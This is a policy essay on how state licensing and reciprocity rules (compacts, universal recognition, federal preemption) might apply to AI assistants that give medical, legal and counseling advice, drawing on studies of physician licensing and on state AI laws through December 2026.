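In *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, Oh and Kleiner (2025) studied Idaho, Montana and South Dakota, which now accept doctors' licenses from every other state. Montana was the first of the three, in March 2019. All three had joined the medical compact in 2015, so the study measures what universal recognition added to the compact. Oh and Kleiner compared them with eight states that joined the compact in the same year but did not extend universal recognition to doctors.

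After the change, a larger share of adults aged 25 to 64 had a personal doctor or other regular provider. NBER's *Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition and Healthcare Access* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that the gain peaked at about six percentage points and was three to four points after four years. The gain was clear among people over 45 and uncertain among younger adults. Routine checkups did not increase significantly.

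Oh and Kleiner also report that fewer people went without seeing a doctor because of cost, but this result is weaker. Among people aged 45 to 64, a difference had already appeared about a year before the change. The NBER summary's description of the chart mentions no clear trend.

More doctors worked in two or more states, although the increase was statistically significant in only some periods. Doctors did not move to the three states, and Oh and Kleiner conclude that the extra care came from doctors who traveled or worked by video. To check whether something else about these laws could explain the results, they added Iowa, Utah and Wyoming, which had passed universal recognition laws that left out doctors, to the group that had changed its rules. The effect was then no longer significant.

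Another study compared Arizona, Kansas, Mississippi and New Hampshire, which recognize out-of-state medical licenses, with Colorado and Connecticut. Access to care did not clearly improve in the first four states. This makes sense for Arizona, Kansas and Mississippi, which require the doctor to live in the state and so shut out those who would have worked from elsewhere. New Hampshire has no such rule. But with only two states in the comparison group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

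The medical compact on its own seems to have had a small effect. In Medicare records from 2014 to 2020, doctors whose main state had joined the compact opened about 3% more practices in other states, mostly in other member states (Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons, *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*). The records list practice locations, so they may miss a doctor who sees distant patients by video from the same office.

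*Permissive Telehealth State Licensure Policies Are Associated with Increased Telehealth Utilization* (Vakkalanka, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined remote care directly, using 141 million outpatient visits by Medicare patients. Before the pandemic, the odds that a visit was a remote one with an out-of-state provider were 2.24 times as high in compact states as elsewhere. During the pandemic, the odds were 26% lower in compact states than elsewhere. Patients in compact states had slightly more remote visits with local providers in that period, so local doctors may have replaced some distant ones. Easier licensing therefore doesn't always lead to more care across state lines.

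None of these studies measured quality, so they cannot show whether it fell. Oh and Kleiner cite earlier research as evidence that compacts improve services, but their own data cover only access, cost and the supply of doctors.

State licensing keeps scarce human professionals from patients in other states who need them. An AI assistant isn't scarce in this way, because a service that runs in Illinois can run in Idaho the same day. A state can only allow, delay or exclude it. The finding on residence is the most relevant to AI, because location requirements mainly exclude providers who work from elsewhere, as an AI assistant always does.

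### What changes at the state line

The case for a separate license in each state is strongest where the right advice depends on the state, as it often does in law. A landlord generally has 14 days to return a tenant's deposit in New York, 21 in California and 30 in Texas. A person injured in an accident usually has one year to sue in Tennessee and six in Maine.

Medicine varies much less from state to state. A heart attack needs the same treatment in Ohio and Tennessee, the FDA approves drugs for the whole country, and doctors everywhere take the same national exams. Some diseases are local, such as valley fever in Arizona, but doctors need to know where the patient has been, whichever state's law governs the visit. State law does affect some medical advice, for example on abortion or on when a teenager can consent to treatment. Differences between countries are larger. A blood sugar reading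 of 7 is unremarkable on a British meter and would be close to fatal on an American one, because the two countries use different units.

Counseling falls in between, because therapy for panic attacks is the same everywhere but a counselor's duties in an emergency vary by state. If a patient seriously threatens to kill a named person, a California therapist has a duty to protect that person, while a Texas therapist may tell the police but doesn't have to. Texas requires everyone to report suspected child abuse, while many other states require it only of professionals listed in the law. States also differ on who can have a patient held for treatment and for how long.

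A state that licensed an AI counselor would have to decide which of these duties the company takes on. A human counselor hears a few threats in a career and can judge each one with some knowledge of the client. A company with millions of users would have to judge thousands, and under a cautious rule it could send police to many people who didn't mean what they typed.

Tests suggest that AI models are more accurate about the law in some places than in others. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models from 2023 about federal court cases. The models were most accurate on Supreme Court cases and least accurate on trial court cases. Among appeals courts, they did better on those covering New York and California than on those in the middle of the country.

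*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research tools on questions about each state's unemployment insurance law that government lawyers had already answered. Two commercial tools matched the lawyers' answers 58% and 64% of the time, and a specialized system matched them 83% of the time. The researchers found that many of the specialized system's apparent errors were provisions the lawyers had overlooked. A licensing authority that tested AI on 50 states' laws would first need a more reliable set of correct answers.

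Neither study observed tenants or defendants using a current assistant. These users may not mention their state or know that it matters, so an assistant that can give every state's rule correctly could still apply the wrong one.

### Locating the user

To obey state licensing rules, a company has to know where each user is. It has several ways to find out, and each can fail:

- The user's internet address usually reveals the country, but it can give the wrong state, especially on a mobile network or near a border.
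- A billing address shows where the user lives, while American health law depends on where the patient is during the visit. Free users may have no billing address.
- A phone's GPS is precise, but the user has to share it.
- The user can simply say, and can also lie.

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's internet traffic through a computer somewhere else, so a person in Chicago can appear to be in Indianapolis. Sports-betting apps may take bets only in certain states, so they require precise location data and check for VPNs. An AI company could do the same, but it would then hold a record of where people were when they asked about depression or an arrest.

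Travel causes problems even when the location is accurate. If a commuter from Indiana discussed panic attacks with a therapy app on the train to Chicago, an app licensed only in Indiana would have to stop at the Illinois line. For legal questions, the user's location may be the wrong thing to check. A New Yorker on vacation in Florida who asks about the lease on a Brooklyn apartment needs New York law. An assistant that relied on the phone's location would apply Florida's rules, so it would have to ask where the apartment is. If a user asked about both divorce and depression in one conversation, the assistant could need to apply one state's law and hold another state's health license.

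A company can also block a whole state. Slingshot AI blocked its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy. It showed people there who downloaded the app a message asking them to write to their legislators. In the message, the company complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but left general chatbots free to cause harm.

The complaint is self-interested, but research on another kind of website gives it some support. Many states have required pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, and the largest site blocked visitors from several of those states instead. Lang and colleagues (2025) found that where such laws passed, searches for that site fell by about half, while searches for a large site that ignored the laws rose by about half and searches for VPNs rose by about a quarter. People may behave differently when they want advice, but the result suggests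 that blocking sends some users to services that are less likely to follow the law.

Blocking is harder for a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI would probably not withdraw ChatGPT from Illinois because some users there talk about their feelings. It would have to identify the conversations that count as therapy and stop only those. Software that blocked too broadly could cut off someone asking for help in a crisis.

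### Counting the approvals

Suppose a company's AI assistant gives medical, legal and counseling advice in all 50 states. The company makes four significant updates a year, and each update needs a new review for each profession. That means 600 reviews a year if every state does its own, or 12 if all the states accept one another's reviews.

Suppose an AI assistant is licensed in three professions and updated four times a year. With no reciprocity, every state reviews every update for each profession, which makes 50 × 3 × 4 = 600 reviews a year. If 40 states join a compact for each profession, one home state reviews each update for all 40 and the other ten do their own reviews, which makes 11 × 3 × 4 = 132. National licensing would need 3 × 4 = 12.

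| | Full reviews a year | Cost at $50,000 each | Chance that every review of one update in one profession is on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reciprocity | 600 | $30 million | 8% |
| Compact of 40 states | 132 | $6.6 million | 57% |
| National license | 12 | $600,000 | 95% |

The last column assumes that each reviewer independently meets the deadline 95% of the time, so the chance that all *n* reviewers meet it is 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is 50, 11 or 1. Until the slowest state finishes, the company has to hold the update back everywhere or run different versions in different states. If the update corrects a dangerous drug recommendation, users in the slow states keep the faulty version.

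The numbers are invented, and a regulator that required full reviews only for new models would need fewer reviews, but the ratio of 50 to 11 to 1 would stay the same. The compact would also require 117 privileges to practice, one for each of the other 39 members in each profession, but these involve a form and a fee rather than a new examination.

Small states would suffer most from separate reviews. Twelve reviews a year at $50,000 each would cost $600,000 per state, which is about a dollar for each resident of Wyoming and less than two cents for each Californian. A company might reasonably skip Wyoming. Yet the gains in access to doctors that Oh and Kleiner found were in three thinly populated states much like Wyoming.

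One reviewer can catch what another missed, which is a good argument for two or three separate examiners, but not for 50. If each reviewer misses a dangerous fault one time in five, two independent reviewers both miss it one time in 25, and three all miss it one time in 125. That leaves very little for the other 47 states to find. And if the states used the same tests, they would tend to miss the same faults.

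### Reciprocity rules applied to a model

Existing reciprocity systems could cut the number of reviews, but they rely on facts about people that don't carry over to software.

The medical compact requires doctors to have a real tie to their home state, such as doing a quarter of their work there. No state has a quarter of the US population, so a national assistant would fail that test almost everywhere. An AI compact could use the company's headquarters instead, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, which had joined none of the fifteen health compacts by April 2024. If an AI compact had the same members, the three companies would have no eligible home state.

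The home state would also have great power over the advice people receive in other states. Under the counseling compact, only the home state can act against the license itself. That works when the state has no special reason to protect the counselor. But a state might hesitate to shut down a company that employs thousands of its residents, even if most of the injured users lived elsewhere.

A shared disciplinary record would be more useful for AI than it is for doctors, because the same faulty model can be in use in both Ohio and Tennessee, while a careless surgeon in Ohio is no evidence about surgeons in Tennessee. The record would have to list the company, the model version and the services built on it. If Ohio found that a counseling app encouraged users to stop their medication, Tennessee could then check the other apps that run the same model.

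Automatic suspension, as in the medical compact, is riskier for an assistant because it would let one state cut off users in all the others. States could instead agree that warnings and repair orders take effect everywhere, while each state decides for itself whether to suspend.

A local-law exam suits software well. A counselor who wants to practice in ten states may have to study for ten tests, but a model can take 50 in an afternoon. Most of the work would fall on the examiners, who would have to revise the questions after every legislative session and test each new version of the model. They should also omit the state from some questions to see whether the assistant asks which one applies.

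Universal recognition requires one state to trust another's decision. A failed bill in the Iowa General Assembly had reciprocity rules resembling those in the Cicero act. It would have let Iowa's board turn away a company licensed in another state if that state's rules protected patients materially less well, but the board generally could not have made the company prove again that it met the initial requirements. The board would therefore have had trouble acting if the other state had identical rules but enforced them very differently. The bill would also have made a product with FDA clearance for a specific use automatically eligible for one class of license.

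### Choosing the laxest state

If other states must accept a company's first license, the company will look for the state that grants licenses most easily. American banks did something similar. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in any state the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota soon removed its cap on rates, and Citibank moved its credit card business there. Other states kept their caps but could no longer enforce them against national banks based elsewhere.

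Doctors have little opportunity to do this because the exams are national, accreditors set common standards for medical schools, and the compacts base the home state on where the doctor lives or works. A software company, by contrast, can set up a subsidiary in another state in days.

The Cicero Institute promotes its act as an "Anti-California" strategy that would bring companies and high-tech jobs to the states that pass it. A legislature that wants those jobs has a reason to make its license easy to get, while most of the patients who bear the risk live in other states and can't vote in its elections.

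Competition might also raise standards. Hospitals and insurers may refuse to deal with a company licensed by a state known for approving everything, so a startup might prefer a demanding regulator with a good reputation. But someone using a free chatbot at home is unlikely to check which state licensed it.

The exception for less protective states offers some defense if a state can gather evidence before the deadline, which is 90 days in most cases under the Iowa bill. Nonalgorithmic adds that the Cicero act's latest version stops a state's other licensing boards from restricting reliance on licensed AI services, so the receiving state's medical board couldn't step in if the exception failed. The compacts for human professionals have a better safeguard, because their members agree on minimum standards before recognizing one another's licenses. Nobody has yet agreed on such standards for AI.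 No state has enacted a reciprocity rule for AI practitioners, so the race to the laxest state remains a prediction.

### What state differences are good for

State rules on AI therapy range from a ban in Illinois to permission in Utah for chatbots that make certain disclosures. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho, like Tennessee, now bars chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. According to Hooper Lundy, Nebraska passed a law in April 2026 that requires conversational AI to identify itself and bars it from presenting itself as designed for professional mental health care.

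Supporters of state regulation see these differences as experiments. The study of early midwives and Oh and Kleiner's study both depended on states having made different choices. Neither comparison would have been possible if Congress had imposed one rule on the whole country.

AI makes these experiments harder to interpret. Illinois residents can still discuss their problems with ChatGPT, so a comparison with Indiana would mostly measure the effect of losing some specialized apps. States also have to collect results, as Utah is doing for prescription renewals. A ban or a disclosure law produces no data unless somebody records what happens to users afterward.

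Sherman (2026) told regulators in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* that Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted regulatory sandboxes for health care AI by June and that seven more states were considering them. Hooper Lundy also lists Arizona as having an active sandbox. A national coalition is preparing bills for the 2027 legislative sessions. But Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a license, so a compact that includes every state looks unlikely.

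Local enforcement is another argument for state power. Pennsylvania sent its own investigator to test Character.AI and took the company to court without waiting for a federal agency. When 50 states can investigate, a dangerous service is less likely to escape notice, and residents can take complaints to a nearby official.

This works only if state officials have the time and skill to act. A review of minutes from 63 medical boards found that only 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023, according to Sherman, a lawyer with the Federation of State Medical Boards who was giving personal views. Most boards were still learning about AI, and only a handful had begun to test or buy AI tools for their own work. It can also be unclear who in a state is in charge. In Utah, an AI policy office approved the prescription pilot, and the medical board's objections did not stop it.

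State variation can undermine local control. A company that wants to run one version of its assistant may design it for the strictest large state. If that state were California, its legislature would decide what the assistant tells people in Idaho, who can't vote in California. The company could avoid this with separate settings for each state, but it would then have to test 50 versions.

These arguments apply to different parts of a license. Medical knowledge varies little by place, so one competent examiner could test it for all the states, perhaps with a second as a check. States have good reason to keep responsibility for local law, emergency duties and complaints, which vary by place or need someone nearby. Bergman's proposal for a federal license divides the work roughly this way, but it covers only medicine. An exam for legal advice would mostly test local law.

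### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress could end the argument by displacing state laws, which is called preemption. It had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts, and none of them produced a statute:

- In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force that would contest state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws counted as "onerous" could also no longer receive some federal broadband money.
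- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In June, House members circulated a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported.
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal policy overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

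The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Its case is strong on the executive order, because a federal statute or a regulation authorized by one can displace state law, but an order to the attorney general only starts lawsuits. Lawsuits can still influence state law. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

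The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws and regulate deployers and users. On November 19, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

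Most licensing proposals would probably be allowed under the original text, because a license for the company that offers a medical service regulates a deployer, and the bans on unauthorized practice are general laws. Bressman and colleagues' plan to license a developer's base model would be more likely to be barred if a state adopted it, because a state could hardly supervise such a license without audits or incident reports. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so a court would have to decide in which role a state was regulating it.

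A federal floor could be hard to apply if Congress ever extended it to professional advice. Illinois's ban would presumably count as more protective than a federal license. A law like the Cicero act is harder to classify, because it adds requirements for companies but also lets them do things that other states forbid. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the new Congress could pass a federal standard. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

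### The Federation's workgroup

State medical boards could also coordinate without Congress. In May 2026 the FSMB announced a workgroup on AI to prepare a report with recommendations, model guidelines or both. The workgroup will study AI sold directly to patients, AI inside health systems and the new state sandboxes, look for regulatory gaps, and collect good practices on consent, record-keeping and standards of care.

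The workgroup does not appear to have proposed anything yet. According to Sherman's timeline, its report will go to the Federation's House of Delegates in April 2027. By then, most state legislatures will be well into their 2027 sessions or finished with them, so the first licensing and sandbox bills may pass without the workgroup's advice.

The Federation's earlier policy (FSMB, 2024) emphasized human accountability and clinician education. But it also advised boards to review how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they could oversee "those who provide healthcare, human or otherwise" (quoted in JD Supra). A board could follow this advice by treating an AI service as a practitioner or by treating its work as unauthorized practice.

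The workgroup's published task is to support a consistent approach across jurisdictions, but the task doesn't mention an interstate compact for AI or a common exam. The Federation helps run the US Medical Licensing Examination and keeps the national file on disciplined doctors, so it has experience with two things that reciprocity for AI would need. The Federation can't require states to adopt its recommendations. Its 69 member boards grant the licenses under state law.
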